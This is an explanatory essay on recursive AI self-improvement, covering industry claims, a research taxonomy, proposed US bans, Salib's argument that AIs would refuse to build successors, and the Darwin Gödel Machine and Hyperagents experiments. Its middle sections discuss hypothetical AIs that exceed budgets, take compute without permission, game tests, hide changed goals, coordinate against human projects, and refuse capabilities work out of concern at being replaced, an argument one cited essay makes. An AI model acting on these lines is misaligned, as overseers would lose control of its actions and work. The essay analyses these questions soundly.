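The largest AI companies have similar aims, with varying degrees of caution. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

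That month, Anthropic said its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading", it meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The figure therefore measures how much work people hand over, and people could still be choosing every task. Elon Musk had said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improved its Grok models.

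The computer scientist John Thickstun told the same reporters that modest recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, thought the companies were now much closer to full autonomy and called it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". They disagree about how large a change is coming, but in both accounts people are pushing for it.

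Some of the people who give the directive have asked for help in limiting it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Whitesides's office, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

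### What improves and who drives it

A directive to "improve AI" can refer to very different things. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a review of research on self-improving systems, sort them by asking what changes in each round and where the feedback comes from. They write one round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

*X* is what is being improved, *k* is the current version number, and Φ (phi) is the feedback on how well that version did. *I* is the *improver*, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. If a programmer runs an agent on a set of coding problems and then rewrites the agent's instructions, the instructions are *X*, the test results are Φ and the programmer is part of *I*.

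| What improves | Example |
|---|---|
| The output | A model criticises its own answer and rewrites it |
| The foundation model | Developers train a model on its own successful chains of reasoning |
| The scaffold | An agent rewrites its tools, memory or working procedure |
| The environment | A system invents new tasks for an agent to practise on |
| The improver | A system changes how it proposes, tests and selects changes |

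Rewriting an answer usually leaves the system unchanged, so the next task starts from the same point. Changes to the model, the scaffold or the environment can last, but the procedure for producing the next change may stay the same. Liu and colleagues call the process recursive only if the improver itself changes, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls strong self-improvement. A better agent isn't necessarily a better improver, since an agent that writes software well may still be bad at identifying which part of an AI system limits it.

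Liu and colleagues also ask who drives the improvement. In some systems, people judge the results and guide the changes. In others, the feedback comes from the environment, as when a program passes or fails its tests. A third group uses AI models as judges. In the fourth, which they call *evolving feedback*, the way of judging also changes, including the criteria for what counts as better. They arrange the research into seven milestones, starting with rewriting answers and ending with recursive self-improvement. In between are changes to models, scaffolds and environments, and the automation of feedback.

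Liu and colleagues use "who drives" to mean who does the judging, not who has the motive. A company can set up a loop in which one model proposes changes, another grades them, and no person looks at the results for a week. AI drives that loop in their sense, but the company gave the directive. Such a loop could run on systems with no wish to improve anything.

Whatever replaces human judgement in the loop determines what the loop improves. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent gains on tasks with checkable answers may not bring the other abilities needed for self-improvement. He cites a summer 2026 experiment in which models tackled the research questions behind papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The models could build the technical set-up but failed to change course when an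 approach was plainly not working. Those models, at least, still needed more from people than the original instruction.

### Restricting the directive by law

Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to restrict or monitor self-improving AI. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the broadest proposal in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, doesn't mention recursive self-improvement by name. The bill would ban any AI system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Despite the bill's title, this seems to cover AGI as well as superintelligence. It might also cover a weaker system that was one easy round of improvement away from AGI. The bill would also pause advanced AI development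 until a new federal agency had set rules, and people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the new Congress.

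Another proposal does name self-improvement. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties. Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ widely, so the effect of such a ban would depend heavily on its wording. Under Ord's very inclusive definition, it could forbid engineers from using a language model to write training code.

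Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced a milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems by themselves, and to test for this ability before companies release a model. Officials could also ask companies that have testing agreements with the government how much development work AI does without human review.

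The bans apply to developers, so they restrict directives but would do little about a drive that appeared in a system built for some other purpose. Tests of ability would be useful whether the goal came from people or from the system itself, since a system that can't do AI research is unlikely to improve itself much.

### Beyond the instruction

Omohundro and his critics can both accept that a system will work on its successor when a company tells it to. They still disagree about whether it might pursue improvement beyond what the company asked for.

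Suppose a company tells a system to make its next model 10% better at writing code, using a fixed amount of computing power. The system might reach 15% within that budget, exceeding the target while still doing the assigned task. Or it might make the model better at passing the company's tests but no better at writing code. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can steer improvement away from its purpose in this way, and that errors can build up from round to round. The company would not get what it wanted, but this could happen without the system having any motive of its own.

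Suppose the system takes computing power from another project because larger experiments would produce a better model, or first rewrites its own scaffold without permission because a more capable researcher would finish the job sooner. In either case, a directive would have led to an instrumental drive. The company supplied the goal, as the critics say it must, and the system found self-improvement useful for reaching it, as Omohundro expected.

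Whether this happens depends partly on how the system treats the limits in its instructions. If it counts the budget as part of the task, exceeding the budget is a failure, but if it treats the budget as an obstacle to a better model, exceeding it can look like progress, as long as the gain is worth the risk of being caught. An instruction with no target, such as "make each model as good as possible", makes the problem worse because it gives no stopping point.

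The source of the directive also becomes less clear after several rounds. People instruct the first system, but if that system then sets its successor's training tasks, instructions and evaluation standard, the successor's directive comes partly from a machine. Drexler's arrangement avoids this as long as people keep deciding what each service is for. Evolving feedback makes that harder, because the criteria for improvement can change between rounds. A company could then withdraw its original instruction while a later system kept following one that no person had written.

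## The case that an AI would have reason to refuse

If a successor might end up with goals that nobody intended, the system that builds it is at risk too. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a better AI would threaten the AI that made it, just as an AI more capable than people would threaten people. He doesn't think self-improvement would be technically difficult.

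The usual argument that advanced AI is dangerous combines Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the premise that alignment (making a system pursue the goals its maker intends) is hard. None of these claims depends on the maker being human. An AI that builds something more capable than itself, without knowing how to align it, may create a competitor it can't stop. In the inequality for when improvement is worthwhile, Salib is claiming that *q*, the chance that the successor abandons the goal, is usually high.

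When Salib writes about what AIs would "fear", he means it metaphorically. His argument requires only a system that acts as if it had goals and beliefs. That is still a demanding requirement, because the system must have goals that it would protect from change.

### Why a successor might want something else

Salib begins with a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. The new system starts dismantling the computers the paperclip AI runs on. When the paperclip AI tries to disable the new system, the new system destroys it. The paperclip AI made the obvious mistake of giving its successor a different goal, so Salib then looks at more careful ways an AI could improve itself.

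People can't write their goals down as a formula, but the AI could give a separate successor a copy of its own *objective function*, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. The two systems could still conflict. If the formula gives each system credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, they compete for the same steel, and the successor is the stronger one. They would agree if the formula counted every paperclip in the world, whoever made it. Salib thinks such formulas will be unusual, because a system rewarded whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little about making them.

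Salib argues that the rivalry would also remain if the two systems shared a single objective function. Their scores would always rise and fall together, but the original may not care about its score. Training rewards a system's behaviour, and the system may learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who care about food and sex. Salib asks how many of them would give up the goal of not starving in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

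He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual environment. Each chest needed a key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let it open more chests. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

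Now suppose the paperclip AI learned to make paperclips by bending metal, and came to value the bending. It trains a successor with the same objective function, which discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, so it counts as an improvement under the objective function. But it uses up metal that the original wanted to bend, so by its own standards the original should not have built it.

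Salib expects highly capable systems to misgeneralise by default. Many different goals earn the same rewards in training, and once a system starts to pursue one of them, further training tends to strengthen it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast, but not by thinking about the number of their descendants. If a system pursues the score itself, for example by tampering with the software that records it, its developers will probably discard it.

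These are good reasons to expect some mismatch between the two systems, but the argument works only if the mismatch is large. If the successor made 100 times as many paperclips and bent only 5% of them, the original would get five times as much bending as before. The successor in Salib's example cares only about casting, which is close to the worst case. The experiment with the keys shows that a learned goal can differ from the intended one, but it doesn't show how much the goals of two systems with similar training would differ.

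### Retraining, copying and speeding up

An AI might hope to avoid the problem by improving itself instead of building something new. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raised this in a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), noting that lawyers and economists worry about agents who don't do what their employers want, but not usually about people who improve themselves. Salib replied that an AI that retrains its own weights risks changing its learned goals. It could start out wanting paperclips and end up tampering with its own score. His argument requires only that the retrained AI might pursue something else, whether or not it is still the "same" AI.

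The AI can't easily protect its learned goals by copying them into an improved version. An objective function is a short piece of code that a programmer can find and read, but learned goals are spread over billions of weights. To transfer them deliberately, the AI would have to work out which weights hold them and what those weights mean. People face the same problem, known as *interpretability*, and it is one of the main obstacles to aligning AI with human goals.

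Exact copies need no new training, so a thousand of them would start with identical goals. Salib accepts that using copies might work, but he sees two dangers. If the goal refers to the AI that holds it, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy is a rival. Large groups also behave in ways that their members don't intend, as companies and governments often do. A reader of a shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum suggested that the AI could delete each copy after a short time or when it finished its task, and forbid copies of copies. The copies' goals would then have little time to diverge, and the copies could use that time to work on alignment.

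Salib's safest case is faster hardware, which he calls a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement. But he thinks it would take many actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, and people might notice and stop it. The factory is a weak point in his argument, since a system could also run on more existing computers. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system to start by renting them. Speed alone could also change a system's priorities. A simulated human brain running thousands of times faster than a normal one would find it hard to deal with such a slow world, and would probably choose to spend its time differently.

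### Which ability comes first

An AI can act on a reason to refuse only if it recognises that reason. Salib therefore considers three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. Whether the AI improves itself or refuses depends on the order in which it acquires them.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
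| Improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves as far as it can without pausing | High |
| Seeing the risk, improvement, alignment | Holds back until it solves alignment | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, improvement | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, seeing the risk, improvement | Improves as far as it can, as soon as it can | High |
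| Alignment, improvement, seeing the risk | Improves as far as it can, as soon as it can | High |

"Alignment" in this table means alignment with the AI's own goals. Early success at it makes an AI more dangerous to people, because an AI that could reliably pass on harmful goals would have no reason to fear its successors.

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. He argues that deliberate self-improvement needs the same understanding plus expertise in AI research. Alignment is harder still, because aligned systems are only one of the many kinds of capable system that someone could build. A researcher trying to build one would probably discover several unsafe ways to improve AI first.

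Human abilities fit this order. Almost anyone can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, only a few people can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib's evidence for the first point is the popularity of *Terminator 2*. When he first posted the paper in May 2023, OpenAI's new GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another, but didn't yet seem very good at AI research.

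The weakest part of this argument is the claim that self-improvement requires understanding one's own goals. A program can search for better network designs without knowing it has goals. Salib accepts that people might use such a program to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement. His ranking therefore applies only to a system that decides to improve itself for its own reasons, and leaves out much of recursive self-improvement, broadly defined.

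Salib also argues that the dangerous rows would be less alarming if they turned out to be likely. If AIs usually solved alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than AI research. People can already do AI research, so they should be close to solving alignment too. If AIs usually solved alignment before they saw the risk, alignment would have to happen without deliberate effort. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent system would discover the same moral truths and act on them. Salib doesn't expect this, but he thinks it could be good news if those truths matched human values.

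In the first row, he expects the AI to see the risk once it reaches about human level, since nearly all people can, and to pause there. The "moderate" rating depends on that happening quickly. An AI that improved itself for two years before it noticed the danger might already be far beyond human control.

### A plateau near human level

Based on the third row, Salib expects progress to level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". By human level, he means that an AI can do every cognitive task as well as an average person. Such an AI would understand the risk but would not know how to solve alignment, so it would wait. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first and give the existing AIs human goals. He warns that they could waste this chance by building superhuman AI themselves, or by letting millions of human-level AIs work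 together so closely that they amounted to one.

A plateau that lasted only until AIs solved alignment might also be short, giving people weeks or months rather than decades. Salib told Rozenshtein that an AI only slightly more capable than people might solve alignment before they did. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in Transformer, puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks at about 600 in 2025. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 AI researchers as good as the best people in the field, each working ten times as fast. If they never had to wait for experiments, they would do as much work in a little over two days as 600 people do in a year.

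Progress had not levelled off by the end of 2026. Transformer reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their leading models have contributed to their own development. This is consistent with Salib's prediction, which was conditional on the AIs having a say, because the companies decide what the models work on. He also said in the podcast that the companies were deliberately building systems that would be good at improving AI.

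Salib's expectation that models would be able to explain the danger before they could do much AI research has held up fairly well. But OpenAI's automated "research intern" and similar systems now do such research when people ask them to, and they can presumably explain the danger at least as well as GPT-4 could. Understanding an argument is evidently not enough to make a system act on it. The system must also have a goal that extends beyond its current task, and expect its successor to threaten that goal. Today's models may not have such goals, in which case they aren't the kind of system Salib was writing about and his prediction remains untested. Experiments that leave models free to stop are better evidence than how models behave when they follow instructions.

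### An earlier economic model

Salib found only one earlier academic paper that formally examined whether an AI would have an incentive to improve itself. In that paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models a paperclip-making AI in a *jungle economy*, where stronger agents take what weaker ones have. People's strengths range from 0 to 1. The AI starts at 0, but it can spend resources to become stronger.

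Suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1. An AI with strength *y* can take everything from the people weaker than it, which comes to 100*y* units. If reaching that strength uses 25*y*² units, each increase in strength gains the AI more than it uses. The AI therefore goes to strength 1, takes all 100 units and has 75 left for paperclips. If reaching strength *y* uses 100*y*² units instead, the AI stops at strength 0.5, having taken 50 units and used 25 of them.

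In this version, the AI becomes stronger without any risk to its goal. Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with more specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip AI would need to switch on an AI whose goal is to gain power. But that AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI and keep all the resources to gain still more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it would do better to leave the other AI switched off.

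The paperclip AI would still switch on an AI that specialised in research, such as finding ways to make paperclips from wood. A research AI has no means of taking resources, so the paperclip AI can keep control of it. The research AI wouldn't build a power-seeking AI either, because doing so would expose it to the same danger. In Gans's model, AIs may therefore become much better at their work without gaining power over people. They get their resources through voluntary trade, so they never leave people worse off.

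Salib disputes two assumptions he finds in this model: that the AI can't solve alignment, and that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power. The second slightly overstates what Gans assumed, since the AI in his model can also create research specialists.

Gans discussed both weaknesses himself. The paperclip AI might design the power-seeking AI to hand over its resources and then stop. Gans replied that the power-seeking AI could never be certain it had finished. If there were any chance its maker would need it again, it would have a reason to stay switched on and might go on gathering power just in case. He was less confident about a single system that could improve itself and commit to keeping its original goal. He wrote that his paper could not establish whether such a system was possible. If it is, the model again predicts that the AI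 takes everything.

Salib's work on learned goals addresses that gap by giving a reason to think a single system would also have difficulty keeping its goal. He assumes only that alignment comes late for an AI, not that it is impossible.

### Improvements that leave the goal alone

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short post on LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion from similar reasoning. It argues that a misaligned AI can't improve rapidly unless it can solve alignment, because no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might have different goals. Several readers thought this claim was too strong. One called the difficulty of alignment "just a speed bump" on the way to rapid improvement.

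Another reader pointed out that people have to put their values into an AI from outside, whereas an AI that improves itself already contains its own values, so it can leave those alone and improve everything else. A third reader asked how the AI could do that without knowing where its values were.

A modern system could partly avoid this problem by improving itself without changing its weights, through better tools, a larger memory, more efficient code or a better scaffold. It wouldn't then need to know which weights hold its goals. These changes could still affect its behaviour, but they carry much less risk than new training.

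Readers of Salib's Alignment Forum post made a similar objection. One expected an AI to find plenty of safe changes that would take it well above human level, such as faster processors, more knowledge of the world or narrow AIs to act as its "fingers". Another said that if they were a mind running on a computer, they would happily accept faster processors and a built-in calculator. They added that the experience and extra intelligence might then help them prove that deeper changes were safe.

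Salib agreed that a somewhat faster processor was unlikely to change an AI's goals. He suggested that "self-improvement" in his argument should mean only changes that could plausibly alter a system's goals in ways it hadn't planned. He also thought the safer changes were less likely to transform what an AI could do. Ord's doubts about how far a better scaffold can take an unchanged model support this. But under the narrower definition, an AI can improve itself in many ways without contradicting Salib's argument. And safe changes that help it solve alignment would shorten his plateau.

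One reader proposed that the AI could make small changes, check each one and restore a backup if its goals had shifted. Salib replied that the changed system would not *want* to go back, because it would now be protecting its new goals. That is a good answer if the changed system controls the backup, but it is less convincing if the original keeps running and tests the new version on a separate computer. The original would then need a test that could detect changed goals even in a successor that was hiding them, which again depends on interpretability.

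### Rivals, gamblers and the indifferent

Salib acknowledges that people understand the danger of advanced AI and are building it anyway. He thinks one reason is competition between companies and countries, and self-improving AIs could end up in the same position.

Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than people do. They could show each other their code to reveal their plans, and an AI could predict some of an exact copy's plans from its own. There would also be very few of these AIs at first, perhaps only one. He even suggests that such AIs might try to stop people from building more capable systems.

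Showing code works only if the other AIs can understand it, and Salib notes in a footnote that this may be hard. If a system's goals lie in billions of unreadable weights, publishing the weights doesn't reveal its plans. An AI that could read a rival's goals could probably read its successor's goals too, and would then have much less reason to fear improvement. Salib's other two points don't have this weakness, but the advantage of there being few AIs disappears as companies build more.

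A rival can greatly increase the risk a system should accept to improve itself. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of achieving its goal now and would have a 90% chance after a free improvement that preserved its goal. With no rival, it should refuse if the risk of losing its goal is above about 44%. Now suppose that if it refuses, a rival has an 80% chance of building a more powerful AI and preventing it from succeeding. Its chance of success then falls from 50% to 10%. If improving first would remove that threat, it should accept a risk of up to about 89%.

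*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, which is addressed partly to future AIs, argues that they should refuse any work on future systems that isn't mainly about safety. One reason it gives is that a model working for an AI company is building its replacement rather than improving itself, and the company will stop using it as soon as the replacement is ready. Another is that the companies that move fastest are also likely to do the least to make sure that the next system shares anyone's values.

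But a system that expects its company to discard it soon may have little to lose. If refusing gives its goal almost no chance, even a successor that probably won't share the goal can be a better option. One reader of the essay thought early AIs might be so much worse off than people that they would prefer to gamble. A system may also misjudge the risk, as readers of both posts pointed out. One of them noted that an AI under pressure to be productive might come to believe that its alignment methods were good enough.

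In reply, another reader argued that uncertainty is a large part of why people race. Human abilities stay much the same, so people settle disputes about AI risk slowly. If the danger is real, AIs should become more certain of it as they become more capable, and more willing to cooperate. This is plausible for a system free to act on its conclusions. But as the essay accepts, an AI company can keep retraining a model until it stops refusing, so the systems that end up doing the research may be those that don't object.

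Other systems might go ahead because they don't care what their successors want. Even if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a more capable successor, the hundredth can still build one. Its goal might be to create as much intelligence as possible, whatever that intelligence then does. Or it might be an agent asked to make a piece of code run faster, with no reason to consider whether the code will later help train a competing AI. Salib's argument shows at most that a certain kind of goal-directed system would refuse, and a company that wants the work done can use another kind.

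People have acted out these choices in role-playing games about the future of AI. In one game, described by a reader of the essay, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with human ones, but they still refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to control the result. In another, the American AI stopped helping until the company gave power to people it trusted. Human players made these decisions, so the games show that people find Salib's reasoning natural, not that an AI would.

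### If alignment is easier for an AI

Salib's argument depends on alignment being about as hard for an AI as it is for people, but there are several reasons to doubt this. An AI can run experiments on copies of itself. It also knows that its training method produced at least one system with its goals, namely itself, whereas no training method has ever produced a human being. A commenter on the essay about refusal argued that small variations on the AI's training method should therefore produce similar systems.

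An AI might also build a different kind of system that is easier to align. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI made of unreadable weights might work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. Contrary to Salib, the supplement predicts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. A comprehensible successor would remove the main obstacle Salib describes, but the first AI would still have to know its own goals well enough to write them down.

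Passing goals on to a successor may be easier if the goals are simple. An AI that wants only paperclips might be able to specify its goal exactly, while one that cared about people in all the ways they want might find this almost impossible. The risk of goal drift would then deter the AI with good values from improving itself more than it would deter the one that wants paperclips. However, it isn't clear how much simplicity helps, because even a simple goal has to survive the successor's training.

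Salib's reassurance about the dangerous rows also fails if alignment is easier for AIs than for people. He argued that if AIs could solve alignment early, people should be able to solve it soon as well. But an AI might learn to pass on its own goals while people still had no way to give it theirs.

Small steps could also weaken the case for refusal. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, AIs as capable as people would at first face an alignment problem quite similar to the one people face now. They might begin by building something only slightly better than themselves. If each step carried a 2% risk of changing the goal, many systems would accept it, but the original goal would have only about a 36% chance of surviving 50 steps. An AI that looked far enough ahead might therefore refuse the first step. An AI that looked only one step ahead would continue, and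 a later system whose goal had already changed would have no reason to protect the old one.

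## Does rewriting its own program make a system more capable?

An AI needs a way to tell whether any change to itself is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set the strictest standard in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will do better. Later systems replaced proof with testing, and by the end of 2026 several had rewritten parts of themselves and scored higher as a result. The significance of those scores depends on what each system changed and how its makers tested it.

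### Proof before change

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its goal and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. It tries to prove a statement of the form

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Here *u* is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life, and "switch" means replacing its code with one particular new program. When the search finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program can replace every part of the old one, including the search for proofs.

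The standard is strict because the right-hand side, the value of waiting, includes the value of every better rewrite the machine might find if it keeps searching. Schmidhuber used this to show that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, it never accepts a small gain when waiting for a larger one would be worth more.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to reject any change that it can't prove is an improvement, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber replied that people couldn't do much about unprovable improvements either. But testing can find changes that help even when nobody can prove that they do.

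The search could also take far too long. The machine runs many proof-writing programs in turn and gives each longer program less time, because there are more of them. Suppose the first useful program is 30 instructions long, and each instruction is one of ten. The search could then take on the order of 10³⁰ times as many steps as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proved that the search is as fast as possible in a technical sense that ignores constant factors like this one. The machine could later speed up its own search, but only after the original search has found a first proof.

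Even a fast proof search needs axioms, and nobody knows how to write useful ones for a system whose behaviour depends on billions of learned weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and running software. A new tool for running tests might help the agent or confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task. The agent's designers have no practical way to prove which will happen, but they can test the agent with and without the tool.

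### Copy, edit, score, keep

A system can test changes to its program instead of proving beforehand that they will help. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes his work in the 1990s on systems that modified themselves and then undid changes that had not sped up their rewards in the long run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to coding agents. It starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and then repeats four steps:

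1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. That agent examines the logs of its own coding attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then a larger set if it passes the first stage.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

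The agents edit their own code, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%, on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A human engineer might have made many of the changes. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, so later agents added tools for viewing a few lines and replacing a short passage. Some attempted each task several times, then called a model to choose the best attempt.

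Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made every edit, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, each new agent replaced the last, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The archive avoids this problem. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

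The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Every agent was a new scaffold around the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Letting the improver change too

People had written the step that turns an agent's logs into instructions for its next edit, and the agents couldn't change it. The design also relied on testing the agents on coding, because an agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code.

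In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits. A hyperagent is one editable program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work that the researchers score, and the *meta agent* edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of that program, it can also rewrite how it makes edits.

The starting version was deliberately simple. Its task agent called a language model once and returned the response. Its meta agent received the location of the code, the results of earlier rounds and the number of rounds left, along with an instruction to modify any part of the code. Because the system was following an instruction, the experiment tests its ability to rewrite itself rather than its drive to do so.

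"Any part" had limits, too. The meta agent could change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the model. It couldn't change the foundation model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also couldn't change the rule for choosing which agent to edit next, which gives each agent in the archive a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

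where *a* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores so far, and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. Suppose *m* is 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.5 and has none gets about 0.27. The weaker but less explored agent is therefore 2.7 times as likely to be the next parent.

In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Over five runs of 80 rounds, their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, where 1 means solving every task. Making the improver editable therefore gave hyperagents no clear advantage in the one field where the earlier system already worked, although they reached a similar level without instructions written specifically for coding.

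### Two tasks outside coding

Zhang and colleagues next ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether leading AI conferences had accepted research papers. The other was to write *reward functions*, formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. During the run, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

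| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, written for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hand-built baseline | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The scores are medians over five runs on tasks the agents had not seen. The full system did significantly better than either reduced version on both tasks, so the editable improver and the archive both helped. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so a person who rewrote the editing instructions for the new tasks got most of the same benefit.

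The agent's judgement improved much less than its rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review suggests. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and accept that part of the early gain came from learning the format. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, which suggests that about half the papers had actually been accepted. A program that guessed at random in the right format would therefore have scored about 0.5. Only the last 0.2 or so reflects skill at telling good papers from bad ones, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.75 includes the hand-built baseline's score.

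The same problem affects the comparison with the version whose meta agent never changes. That version typically failed to correct the output format in 100 rounds. The scoring rules made this failure lower its score further, because an agent that failed a short first test on either task received zero for all the remaining work on both. The robot task is a fairer comparison, since the version with the unchanging meta agent made some progress there.

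The scores on the robot task are closer together, but the resulting behaviour differs. A formula that only rewards height teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping gets its body higher, but a good formula has to let the robot crouch first. The full system almost always produced formulas that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often produced formulas that only made it stand.

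Some of the meta agent's changes to itself show why later edits worked better. It wrote code to collect the results of earlier rounds and add a summary to its own instructions. It also built a memory file. In one entry, it recorded that the latest version accepted 94% of papers and that accuracy had fallen to 52%, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous round, and planned stricter grounds for rejection. Human engineers routinely keep notes like these, but the starting meta agent had no way to do so.

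### Did the improver itself get better?

Rising scores can't settle this question because, as Liu and colleagues warned, an agent that gets better at its tasks doesn't necessarily get better at making improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts self-improvement as recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by having evolved meta agents do a new task, building programs that grade solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They chose hyperagents whose descendants had improved most in the runs on paper review and robot rewards. Each grading program gives a solution one of four marks, and its score is the share of marks that match those of human experts. The meta agents could no longer change themselves, so any difference between them had to come from what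 they had gained earlier.

| Part carried over | Gain after 50 rounds, in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
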